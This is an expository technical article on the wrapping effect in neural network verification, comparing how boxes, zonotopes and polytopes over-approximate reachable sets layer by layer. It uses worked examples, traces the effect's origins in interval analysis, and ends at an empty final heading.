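# The wrapping effect when neural network reachable sets are chained layer by layer

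## What is a reachable set, and why do verifiers replace it with a larger one?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets some requirement on every input in a given set. A typical requirement is robustness, which means that an image classifier should give the same label to a picture and to every copy whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most some small amount ε. Testing cannot prove robustness, since there are infinitely many copies and even a determined search can miss the misclassified ones. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard attack at ε = 0.1, with 200 search steps and ten random restarts, found no misclassified copy, but an exhaustive search found one that the same network labels a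 two.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Many verifiers pass the whole input set through the network layer by layer and check where the outputs fall. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation, so at each layer they use a simpler, larger set instead. The extra points then pass through the later layers along with the real ones. The wrapping effect is the excess that builds up as this happens at every layer.

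### Networks and reachable sets

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, each of which uses only the values of the layer before. A layer takes a vector z and returns

ReLU(Wz + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases), and ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of the result is the value of one neuron. The part inside the brackets is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, and the last layer often consists of that part alone.

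Given a set X of inputs, the reachable set of a layer is the set of all values the layer can take when the input is in X. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes the reachable set for the output of a network f as { f(x) : x in X }.

The following network is small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and it computes

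- a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(a) and h2 = ReLU(b)
- s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2
- y = s + d

All the biases are zero, and b denotes a neuron, not a bias. There is no ReLU between the last two lines, so anyone building this network for use would merge them. They are separate here so that the computation can be interrupted between them. Substituting gives y = (h1 + h2) + (h1 − h2) = 2·h1, so h2 does not affect the output.

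The largest value of a is 2, at x1 = x2 = 1, so h1 ranges over [0, 2] and y over [0, 4]. The maximum of d is 2, at the same input, and its minimum is −2, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. h1 and h2 can each reach 2 but never on the same input, so adding their maximums would overestimate the maximum of s. The sum of the ReLUs of a and b equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Here a + b = 2·x1, so none of the four exceeds 2, and s ranges over [0, 2].

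### What a proof about a larger set is worth

An over-approximation of a reachable set is any set that contains it, possibly along with outputs the network cannot produce. Verifying a network means showing that all its reachable outputs lie in a permitted set. If an over-approximation lies inside the permitted set, the reachable set does too, so the network is verified.

When a verifier checks a larger set in place of the reachable set, a failed proof does not show that the network breaks the rule. Suppose no input drives the output y below 0, and the verifier has established only that y lies in [−1, 5]. This proves that y never exceeds 6, but it cannot confirm that y is never negative, because the interval contains −1. From the failed proof alone, the verifier cannot tell whether a real input breaks the rule or only the extra points in the interval do. It also cannot settle the question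 by testing the point −1, because the interval does not supply an input that would produce it.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Verifiers built purely on over-approximation are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The strongest current tools combine the two approaches, using quickly computed enclosures to speed up a search that splits the problem into cases.

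### Why not keep the exact set?

An affine map may rotate, stretch or flatten a flat-sided convex set, but the result is still a single flat-sided convex set. The ReLU complicates exact computation only at unstable neurons, whose inputs can be negative or positive over the set, because an exact method has to treat the two cases separately. At a stable neuron, the input is either never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, or never positive, so the ReLU outputs zero.

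Yang, Tran and colleagues do this geometrically in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020). For each neuron, they check whether the corners of the current set lie on both sides of the surface where that neuron's input is zero. If so, they divide the set along that surface, leave the positive part unchanged, and flatten the negative part by setting that coordinate to zero. They may then divide each piece again at the next neuron.

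Both hidden neurons of the example network are unstable, which gives four on/off patterns. With both off, s equals 0. With only h1 on, it equals x1 + x2, with only h2 on, it equals x1 − x2, and with both on, it equals 2·x1. Every ReLU network similarly computes one affine function for each pattern that can occur, over a region with flat sides. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this as a theorem, with the exact network as a union of up to 2^N such regions for N ReLUs. According to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), even a single ReLU layer acting on an image set of N pixels can produce on the order of 2^N sets. Fifty unstable neurons allow about 10^15 patterns.

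Most patterns never occur, so the worst case overstates the problem. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, cite a parallel algorithm that can enumerate every region for networks with thousands of neurons. They still consider full enumeration generally infeasible, even for small networks, because very many regions do occur.

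A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Deciding whether any permitted input leads to a specified set of outputs is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The original proofs had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. They attribute the difficulty to the on/off pattern, because once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

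*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the exact set as one object instead of many pieces, using hybrid zonotopes, which combine binary and continuous variables. But the object grows with the number of unstable ReLUs, and the paper later keeps the exact form for only a chosen number of them and approximates the rest.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes

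An enclosure must take little memory to store and little computation to propagate through the next layer. Verifiers mostly use three families of shapes.

A box gives each coordinate its own lower and upper bound. With a centre c and a vector of radii r it is the set

{ z : |z − c| ≤ r, coordinate by coordinate }.

In the plane, a box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Any permitted value of one coordinate can occur with any permitted value of another, so a box can't represent how the coordinates vary together. The box hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it.

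A zonotope can hold some of that information. It consists of a centre and a list of fixed vectors, the generators, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1:

{ c + e1·g1 + … + em·gm : every e between −1 and 1 }.

The variables e1, …, em are noise symbols. For example, the zonotope with centre (3, 2) and generators (2, 1) and (0, 1) consists of points (u, v) with u = 3 + 2·e1 and v = 2 + e1 + e2. Both coordinates depend on e1, so they tend to rise together. This zonotope is a parallelogram with corners (1, 0), (1, 2), (5, 4) and (5, 2). A third generator in a new direction would turn it into a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A box is a zonotope whose generators each point along an axis.

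A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities,

{ z : Az ≤ t },

where each row of the matrix A, with its entry of t, puts one flat side on the set. Polytopes need not be symmetric. Adding the inequality v ≤ 3 to the parallelogram slices off its top corner and leaves a pentagon, which no choice of generators can reproduce. This is an inconvenience for verifiers that split sets: as *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) observes, the parts of a split zonotope are in general no longer zonotopes. Polytopes pay for their flexibility in computation. To apply an affine map, a verifier may have to convert the inequalities into a list of corners, move the corners, and convert back, and Yang and colleagues name both conversions as major costs.

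### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method uses boxes from start to finish. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, passes a box through the network and takes the box hull after every layer. For an affine layer, a box with centre c and radii r becomes a box with

new centre Wc + b, new radii |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because a negative weight swaps the ends of its input's interval without making the interval any shorter. Take a neuron that computes 3p − 2q + 1 with p in [0, 2] and q in [1, 3]. The centres are 1 and 2 and both radii are 1, so the new centre is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and the new radius is 3 + 2 = 5. The neuron's input lies in [−5, 5], and p = 2, q = 1 does reach 5.

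The rule for a ReLU is to apply it to both ends of the interval, which turns [−5, 5] into [0, 5]. This works because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

If every point of the incoming box can occur, the affine rule returns the exact range of each coordinate, a fact that *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses in its proofs. But a box may contain combinations of values that the network never produces, and these can make the next interval too wide even when every bound of the incoming box is exact. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an input set that bends into a complicated, non-convex shape as it moves through a network, while IBP encloses it in a new axis-aligned box after each layer.

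IBP is attractive because it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can use it inside the training loop. Gowal and colleagues found that its bounds are often loose on an arbitrary network, but that training against those bounds can change the network so that they become tight. According to Melis and colleagues, all the leading methods for training provably robust networks combine IBP with training on adversarial examples.

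### Cutting a network

A verifier can cut a network by splitting it between two layers and analysing the two parts in turn. From the first part it computes an enclosure S, a set that contains every value the layer at the cut can produce. It then analyses the second part with S as the input set, using no other information about the first. If every point of S leads to a permitted output, the property holds for the whole network, by the same containment argument as before.

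Engineers also reason this way about larger systems. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a car with a neural controller stays on the road in a crosswind. The proof first establishes one inequality about the controller's output, then derives the car's safety from that inequality and the physics, without looking inside the network again. It splits the system at the network's boundary, where a person can write down a meaningful requirement. Hidden values rarely mean anything to a person, so at a hidden layer the verifier has to compute the set itself.

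Verifiers cut a network into parts partly because each part is a smaller problem. A network with 20 unstable neurons on each side of a cut has up to 2^40 on/off patterns, about a trillion. Analysing the two halves separately leaves at most 2^20 patterns in each, about two million in total, as long as the enclosure at the cut is a single convex set and does not make more neurons unstable.

Cutting also makes proofs reusable. Proving a classifier safe against an arbitrary 2×2 patch anywhere on a 28×28 image takes 729 separate proofs, one for each position. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, store a box of hidden values for which they have already proved the correct label. If the enclosure for a new patch position falls inside that box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In one test on a five-layer digit classifier, the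 boxes came from proofs that covered a change of up to 0.1 in every pixel. They contained 61% of the sampled patch enclosures at the first layer and 83% at the fifth, but a match at a later layer saves less work. The gains also depend heavily on the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tried reuse at fixed layers on a broader set of networks. Verification ran up to 1.91 times as fast on some and as much as 14% slower on others, where few enclosures matched and the checks took more time than they saved.

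Fischer and colleagues propagate zonotopes but store boxes, because checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is impractical in high dimensions, while checking a box takes two comparisons per coordinate. Replacing the set at a cut with an enclosure from a simpler family of shapes is called re-abstraction. In each coordinate, the radius of a zonotope's box hull is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries. The parallelogram above has radii 2 + 0 and 1 + 1, so its hull is the square with u in [1, 5] and v in [0, 4], which has twice the parallelogram's area. Suppose the rest of the proof requires v ≤ u + 2. This holds on the parallelogram, where v never exceeds u + 1, but fails at the point (1, 4) in the square. Fischer and colleagues had the same problem and shrank the box until the proof succeeded again, which they could do because a stored box only has to be safe itself.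 A box that replaces the set of hidden values during a proof has to contain all of them, so a verifier cannot shrink it this way.

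## What is the wrapping effect?

The wrapping effect is the excess that builds up when a method encloses a set again after every step. It predates neural network verification; mathematicians first encountered it in the 1960s, when they tried to compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations.

### Origins in interval analysis

Interval analysis calculates with intervals instead of single numbers, so that the result is certain to contain the exact answer. For example, the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7]. Ramon Moore applied it to initial value problems, where the task is to compute a system's later states from its starting state and an equation for its rate of change. *Practical aspects of interval computation* (Moore, 1968) describes a program that advances the solution in short time steps. At each step, the program approximates the solution by a polynomial and uses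 intervals to bound the polynomial's error.

The bounds were accurate to a few units in the last digit over short ranges, but over long ranges they could grow far more than the real uncertainty did. Moore traced the excess growth to the boxes. The solutions that start in a rectangle fill some region by the next time step, and the program has to enclose that region in a new rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Even if the region is a rectangle that rotates without changing size, the enclosures can grow to any width.

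Moore measured the growth for the equations y1′ = y2 and y2′ = −y1, whose solution moves around a circle. Between x = 3 and x = 9, the error bound grew by a factor of 420. When he used coordinate axes that moved with the solution, the bound grew by a factor of about 15.

Kühn (1998) writes in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* that this behaviour gave interval methods a lasting reputation for exponential overestimation. In the late 1980s Rudolf Lohner developed a more effective way of moving the coordinates, and his program AWA became a standard of comparison. However, AWA did not remove the problem. Neumaier (2002) reports in *Taylor forms* that a carefully tuned run could follow an asteroid for only about three revolutions.

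Neumaier wrote about the wrapping effect and arithmetic with ellipsoids in a 1993 paper in the volume *Validation Numerics*. Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, notes that researchers had discussed the effect mainly for differential equations and for systems that evolve in discrete steps. A neural network is also a sequence of steps, and Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) apply the concept to it in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*. They cite Neumaier's paper for the definition, in which each iteration wraps the current set in the smallest box that contains it.

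### A rotating square

Take the square with corners (±1, ±1) and turn it by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

u = (x1 − x2)/√2 and v = (x1 + x2)/√2,

so the turn is a linear layer with weights ±1/√2. The turned square stands on one corner, and its corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the centre. Its box hull therefore has radius √2 in each coordinate and twice the area of the square.

Turning this box by another 45 degrees and taking the box hull again increases the radius by another factor of √2, to 2. But two turns of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself, so the correct radius is 1.

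| Number of turns | Radius with a new box after every turn | Radius of the smallest box around the true set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | √2 | √2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2√2 | √2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |

After eight turns the true set is the original square again, while the computed box has 256 times its area. After 100 turns the box's radius has grown by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (Rump, 1999) uses the same rotation but starts from a single point. The only uncertainty comes from rounding 1/√2, and the repeated boxes magnify it by √2 at every turn.

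After one turn the two radii in the table agree, because the box gives the exact ranges of u and v. But the box also includes corners that no point of the square maps to, such as (√2, √2), because u and v equal √2 at different inputs. These extra points don't loosen the bounds until a later step combines u with v.

Rounding can introduce the initial error, but it does not cause the growth. A review of Barbarosie's *Reducing the wrapping effect* illustrates this with the diamond |x1| + 2|x2| ≤ 2. The smallest box around it has x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1], and its area is twice that of the diamond even in exact arithmetic. Moore could still get tighter bounds by calculating with more digits, because that reduced his initial errors. A robustness verifier can't shrink its initial box this way, because the box is the set of perturbations it has to cover.

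Neumaier shows that a turn by any angle α between 0 and 90 degrees multiplies the box's radius by cos α + sin α. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, but smaller turns can produce more total growth because it takes more of them to complete a given rotation. Completing a full circle in sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees multiplies the radius by about 72, compared with 16 for eight turns of 45 degrees. Four quarter turns leave the radius unchanged, since each one maps the box onto itself.

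For a very small angle h, measured in radians, the factor is close to 1 + h. Many such turns totaling θ therefore multiply the radius by about e^θ, which is 535 for a full circle. This also accounts for the factor of 420 that Moore observed, since his solution turned through 6 radians between x = 3 and x = 9, and e^6 is about 403.

Bounds can also grow without any wrapping. Another of Moore's examples is the recurrence

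I_n = 1 − n·I_(n−1).

Seven steps of interval arithmetic turn the starting interval [0.63, 0.64] for I_0 into [−39.6, 10.8], which is 5,040 times as wide. Every number in the final interval is the result of some starting value between 0.63 and 0.64. The calculation is that sensitive to its starting value, so no better method could narrow the final interval without narrowing the initial one. Each step passes on a single number, so a box can't introduce impossible combinations of coordinates. A network can likewise have wide bounds because it amplifies small changes, and only the width beyond the true range is excess.

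### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic can overestimate a result in a single step. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1]. It computes the lower bound as the lowest value of the first interval minus the highest value of the second, and the upper bound as the highest value of the first minus the lowest value of the second. This overestimate, which comes from treating the two occurrences of x as if they could differ, is called the dependency problem. Rump gives the example of e^x − x, where no algebraic simplification removes the second x. On the same interval, interval arithmetic returns [0, e], although the true range is [1, e − 1].

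Rump lists wrapping and dependency as separate reasons for overestimation. Neumaier instead classes wrapping as a special form of dependence, which arises when a long sequence of nested operations depends on only a few variables. The rotation fits both descriptions. In one turn, x1 and x2 each occur once in the formula for u and once in the formula for v, and interval arithmetic is exact for a formula in which no variable repeats. The repetition appears when the formulas for one turn go into those for the next:

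(u − v)/√2 = ((x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2))/2 = −x2.

In this expression x1 cancels and the two copies of x2 combine, so the radius is 1. The intervals for u and v don't show that both depend on x1, so a program that has only those intervals adds the four terms as if they were independent. Each term has radius 1/2, so the program gets a radius of 2, as in the table.

The last two lines of the example network, which have no ReLU between them, behave in the same way. They compute

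y = s + d = (h1 + h2) + (h1 − h2).

With h1 and h2 in [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives s in [0, 4], d in [−2, 2] and y in [−2, 6]. Collecting the terms first gives y = 2·h1, which lies in [0, 4]. The first range for y is too wide because the box for s and d contains impossible points, such as the corner (4, 2), where y would be 6. When s is 4, h1 and h2 must both be 2, so d is 0. The same excess can also be explained by the two occurrences of h2, which interval arithmetic does not cancel.

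This holds for any chain of linear layers. Suppose a box of inputs with radii r passes through a layer with weights W1 and then a layer with weights W2. Boxing between the layers gives the output radii |W2||W1|r. Multiplying the matrices first gives |W2W1|r, which is exact. To compare the two, follow one input to one output. It contributes once through each hidden neuron, with the product of the two weights on that path as its coefficient. The box between the layers treats these contributions as independent and adds the sizes of the coefficients. The exact calculation adds the coefficients with their signs, so that some may cancel, and takes the size of the total. Therefore

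|W2||W1| ≥ |W2W1|, entry by entry.

The two sides are equal if, for every input and output, no two paths between them have coefficients of opposite sign. Nonnegative weights in both layers guarantee this.

Nonnegative weights in the second layer alone are not enough to make the box bounds exact, as the example network shows. Its first two layers both have the weight matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Without the ReLUs, the two layers compute s = 2·x1 and d = 2·x2, which both range over [−2, 2]. But every entry of |W||W| is 2, so a box between the layers gives [−4, 4] for each. Although s adds the two hidden values with positive weights, its bound is twice as wide as it should be because x2 enters those values with opposite signs.

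With the ReLUs back in place, both inputs still appear twice in s = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), but collecting terms no longer removes the dependency. A method that tracks dependencies through a network must therefore also handle the ReLU's nonlinearity.

Moore ran into the connection between wrapping and dependency when he first programmed his moving axes and the bounds grew faster than they had without the axes. His formulas relied on errors cancelling in subtractions, but the program had already substituted intervals for the variables, so nothing cancelled. He concluded that the cancellation has to be done symbolically, before the intervals are substituted. Convenient software for this did not yet exist, so the formulas had to be derived by hand for each problem.

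### Smallest enclosures do not compose

Each step of interval bound propagation returns the smallest box around the image of the incoming box, but the composition of these steps need not return the smallest box for the whole network. Write hull(S) for the box hull of a set S, and let an input box B pass through a step f and then a step g. Then

hull(g(f(B))) ⊆ hull(g(hull(f(B)))).

The left side is the smallest box containing the output of both steps together, and the right side is the box found by taking the hull after each step. The inclusion holds because f(B) lies inside its hull, and enlarging the input set of g cannot shrink the hull of its output. The two sides need not be equal.

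In abstract interpretation, a general theory of how to approximate the behaviour of programs safely, the best transformer of a single step gives the smallest enclosure of that step's results. A chain of best transformers is still sound, meaning that its result contains every real outcome, but that result may not be the smallest enclosure for the whole chain. It is the smallest in some cases, such as when every weight in a ReLU network is nonnegative. Raising an input then never lowers any neuron, so all neurons reach their maximum at the same corner of the input box and their minimum at the opposite corner, and interval bound propagation gives exact ranges at any depth.

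Kühn also states the principle for balls, where a ball contains all points within a given distance of its centre. If ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which a linear map T can lengthen a vector, then enclosing the result in a new ball after each of n steps multiplies the radius by ‖T‖^n. The true set fits in a ball whose radius has grown by a factor of at most ‖T^n‖, which may be much smaller. The amount of wrapping depends on how one measures distance. If the length of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value, balls in the plane are squares and a 45-degree rotation has ‖T‖ = √2. With ordinary distance, balls in the plane are discs and every rotation has ‖T‖ = 1, so rotating a disc causes no wrapping.

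Discs fail on other maps, though. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2, so together they leave every point unchanged. The first layer turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the smallest disc containing that ellipse has radius 2. The second layer turns this larger disc into an ellipse whose smallest enclosing disc has radius 4. Boxes handle both layers exactly. A shape that works better for one map may work worse for another. Kühn found that no earlier attempt to replace boxes with more elaborate enclosures had eliminated the wrapping effect, and that Lohner's coordinates fail exponentially even in a simple case.

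Turning and stretching together can cause worse wrapping in boxes than a pure rotation. Neumaier gives the example of the matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). It doubles lengths in one direction, halves them in another and leaves areas unchanged, so over many steps the true set grows about twofold per step. A box grows about tenfold per step, because its growth depends on the absolute values of the entries, and the matrix of those values has a largest eigenvalue of 10. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) build on this kind of comparison by treating wrapping as a question of whether the interval method is stable, which lets them use eigenvalues instead of complicated geometry.

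### A claim that stepwise intervals are minimal

The best enclosure at each step is easy to confuse with the best enclosure overall. *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) states in Proposition 2.2 that interval bound propagation returns the smallest interval (a box, in several dimensions) containing all outputs of a network over an input interval. The proposition covers networks of any depth with increasing activation functions, and the proof treats ReLU as increasing.

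The first two layers of the example network are a counterexample. Papamichail and colleagues apply an activation after every layer, so the outputs here are ReLU(s) and ReLU(d). Interval bound propagation bounds s by [0, 4] and d by [−2, 2], so the final ReLUs give the box [0, 4] × [0, 2]. The true range of s is [0, 2], so the smallest box that contains every output is [0, 2] × [0, 2].

The proof goes by induction on the layers. It correctly shows that the interval after the first layer is minimal, and in the example [0, 2] × [0, 2] is the smallest box for h1 and h2. It then assumes minimality after layer i and considers layer i + 1. It correctly states that the new interval is the smallest one around the image of the previous interval, and that it contains the true outputs because the previous interval contained the true hidden values. The mistake is in the next sentence, which infers that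 the new interval is minimal for the whole network because the affine map and the activation each produce a minimal enclosure. These enclosures are minimal for the previous box, but the values that actually reach layer i + 1 may fill only part of that box, and their image may fit in a smaller box.

In the example, the second layer maps the whole square of h1 and h2, including the corner (2, 2), where s is 4. The real hidden values stay away from that corner because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. The induction therefore fails at the first step after the base case.

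In Proposition 4.3, Papamichail and colleagues repeat the claim of minimality for intervals that contain the outputs of both the original network and a linear approximation of it. The intervals in both propositions do contain the required outputs, so a verifier can still use them to prove properties. Papamichail and colleagues also use the intervals to derive an upper bound on the approximation's error, which still holds because it requires only containment.

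## What do boxes, zonotopes and polytopes each lose at a layer?

In the example network, s never exceeds 2, but interval bound propagation gives it the range [0, 4]. A zonotope gives [−1, 3], and the polytope most verifiers use gives [0, 3]. All three start from the same square of inputs, so the differences arise in the layers between the inputs and s.

An enclosure can gain unreachable points at three stages. The affine map and then the activation function may each turn the current set into one that the chosen shape cannot represent exactly. The verifier may then replace a set it could represent exactly with a simpler enclosure, because the exact description has grown too long.

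### The affine map

The first affine map in the example sends the square of inputs to the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). As with the rotating square, the box hull has twice the area and adds unreachable corners such as (2, 2). A box avoids this kind of loss only if each input affects at most one output, which is almost never true in a trained network.

Zonotopes lose nothing under the affine map. The map sends the centre c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg, and leaves the noise symbols unchanged. The square of inputs has centre (0, 0) and one generator for each input, so its image has the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span exactly the diamond.

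An affine map takes a polytope to a polytope, so polytopes are exact too. To avoid converting between inequalities and corners, a verifier can keep the old variables and add equations such as a = x1 + x2. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that such equations lose no precision. Of the methods they consider, only interval bound propagation doesn't use them. Another option is the star set, which Liu and colleagues define as a zonotope whose noise symbols range over a polytope instead of a cube. An affine map then changes only the centre and the generators, not the inequalities on the symbols.

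### The ReLU

At a stable neuron, the ReLU is an affine map, so zonotopes and polytopes remain exact. At an unstable neuron, the input x lies in an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and the graph of y = ReLU(x) is flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u).

**Box.** The rule is

0 ≤ y ≤ u.

The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it turns a box into another box without adding any points. All the excess in interval bound propagation therefore comes from the affine maps. The box does lose the link between the ReLU's input x and its output y, since it allows any y in [0, u] with any x in [l, u].

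**Zonotope.** Here y has to be an affine expression in the noise symbols. The standard rule is

y = λx + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise symbol. To see why it is valid, subtract λx from ReLU(x). The difference is −ul/(u − l) = 2μ at both ends of the interval and 0 at x = 0, and it changes linearly in between. It therefore always lies in [0, 2μ], which is the range of μ + μe. Because x appears in the formula, y keeps all of x's noise symbols, scaled by λ. Krukowski and colleagues build their version the same way, with one common factor for the existing coefficients and one new variable for the approximation error.

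The rule describes a parallelogram in the xy-plane between the lines y = λx and y = λ(x − l). The lower line, y = λx, passes through the origin, so it is negative wherever x is negative and falls to ul/(u − l) at x = l. The zonotope therefore contains negative values of y, which a ReLU never outputs.

**Polytope.** The usual rule is a triangle given by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

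On [−1, 1], the case worked out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the triangle's upper bound is y ≤ (x + 1)/2. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on this interval, the smallest convex set that contains it. It has the same upper edge as the zonotope's parallelogram, but its lower boundary follows the ReLU exactly. A zonotope must be symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle.

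With l = −2 and u = 2, the box allows a rectangle of pairs (x, y) with area 8, the zonotope a parallelogram with area 4, and the polytope a triangle with area 2.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the best convex relaxation of any single bounded neuron is the convex hull of its graph. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, this hull has curved sides, so a polytope can only approximate it, using more faces for a closer fit. Three inequalities describe the hull for a ReLU exactly.

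### The bounds on s

Both hidden neurons of the example network have inputs in [−2, 2], so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2.

With boxes, the computed range of s is [0, 4]. s = 4 would require a = b = 2, the corner that the box added at the affine map.

For the zonotope, let e3 and e4 be the new noise symbols. The rule gives

- h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
- h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
- s = x1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

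The x2 terms cancel, which they do not with boxes, and s ranges over 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The lower end occurs at x1 = −1 with both new symbols at −1. Neither a nor b can be positive when x1 = −1, so both ReLUs actually return 0, but the zonotope allows negative outputs, such as −1/2 for each at x2 = 0.

With the polytope, a linear program finds the largest and smallest s that satisfy all the equations and triangle inequalities. The upper edges are h1 ≤ a/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding them gives s ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The lower edges h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 give s ≥ 0, so s lies in [0, 3].

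| Enclosure | h1 | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Polytope with triangles | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Exact | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |

The zonotope bounds s more tightly than the box at one end and more loosely at the other. Changing the slope does not fix this. Any slope t between 0 and 1 gives a valid parallelogram if its height is the larger of −tl and (1 − t)u, and t = u/(u − l) minimizes that height. Using a smaller t for both neurons gives s in [−2t, 4 − 2t], which shifts the interval without shortening it. At t = 0 the zonotope rule is the same as the box rule. A verifier can compute both bounds and intersect them, which here gives [0, 3], as tight as the bound from the triangles.

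### Why separate triangles stop at 3

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over its input interval, but relaxing both ReLUs this way overestimates the maximum of s by 1. The linear program reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where a = b = 1. Each triangle allows an output of 3/2 at that point, while each ReLU returns 1.

The excess arises because each triangle uses only the range of its own input, even though the affine map kept the diamond exactly. Since 2·ReLU(a) − a = |a|, the upper edge of the first triangle, 2·h1 − a ≤ 2, reduces to |a| ≤ 2 on the true graph. The second triangle likewise gives only |b| ≤ 2, and together these bounds describe the square around the diamond.

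The diamond itself satisfies |a| + |b| ≤ 2. Rewriting this with the same identity gives one inequality about both neurons:

2·h1 + 2·h2 − a − b ≤ 2.

Since a + b = 2·x1, we have s ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, derive this joint inequality for a network with the same first layer. They use it to prove that h1 + 2·h2 never exceeds 4, whereas separate triangles give a bound of only 5. It also makes the upper edges of both triangles redundant, because 2·h1 − a and 2·h2 − b are never negative.

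Relaxing each neuron separately loses precision even when two neurons are identical. Mao and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed by two neurons with x in [−1, 1]. The difference is always 0, but at x = 0 each triangle allows any output from 0 to 1/2, so the bounds on the difference are [−1/2, 1/2]. This is the dependency problem again, because the linear program uses the same x for both neurons but lets the errors of the two triangles vary independently.

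*A Convex Relaxation Barrier* gave this limit its name. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*: the tightness of the triangle limited every fast bound-propagation method then available. Rewriting the network does not always help. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. For example, if the network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1.

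Joint constraints are not the only way past the barrier. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one neuron at a time, but they relate its output to all the values that enter its affine map, instead of to their weighted sum alone. In the example network, their theorem gives

h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

The first inequality holds because x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, and 1 + x2 is never negative. Adding the two inequalities gives s ≤ 2, even though neither involves both neurons. So 3 is the tightest bound possible for relaxations that use only each neuron's own input, a or b.

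This relaxation can need exponentially many inequalities per neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add inequalities only as needed, using an algorithm that finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast propagation method verified more cases than a full linear program with triangles at every neuron. But the inequalities are tightest only when the values entering the neuron fill a box. In deeper layers those values depend on one another, and a relaxation that assumes a box does not capture that dependence.

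### What joint relaxations achieve and cost

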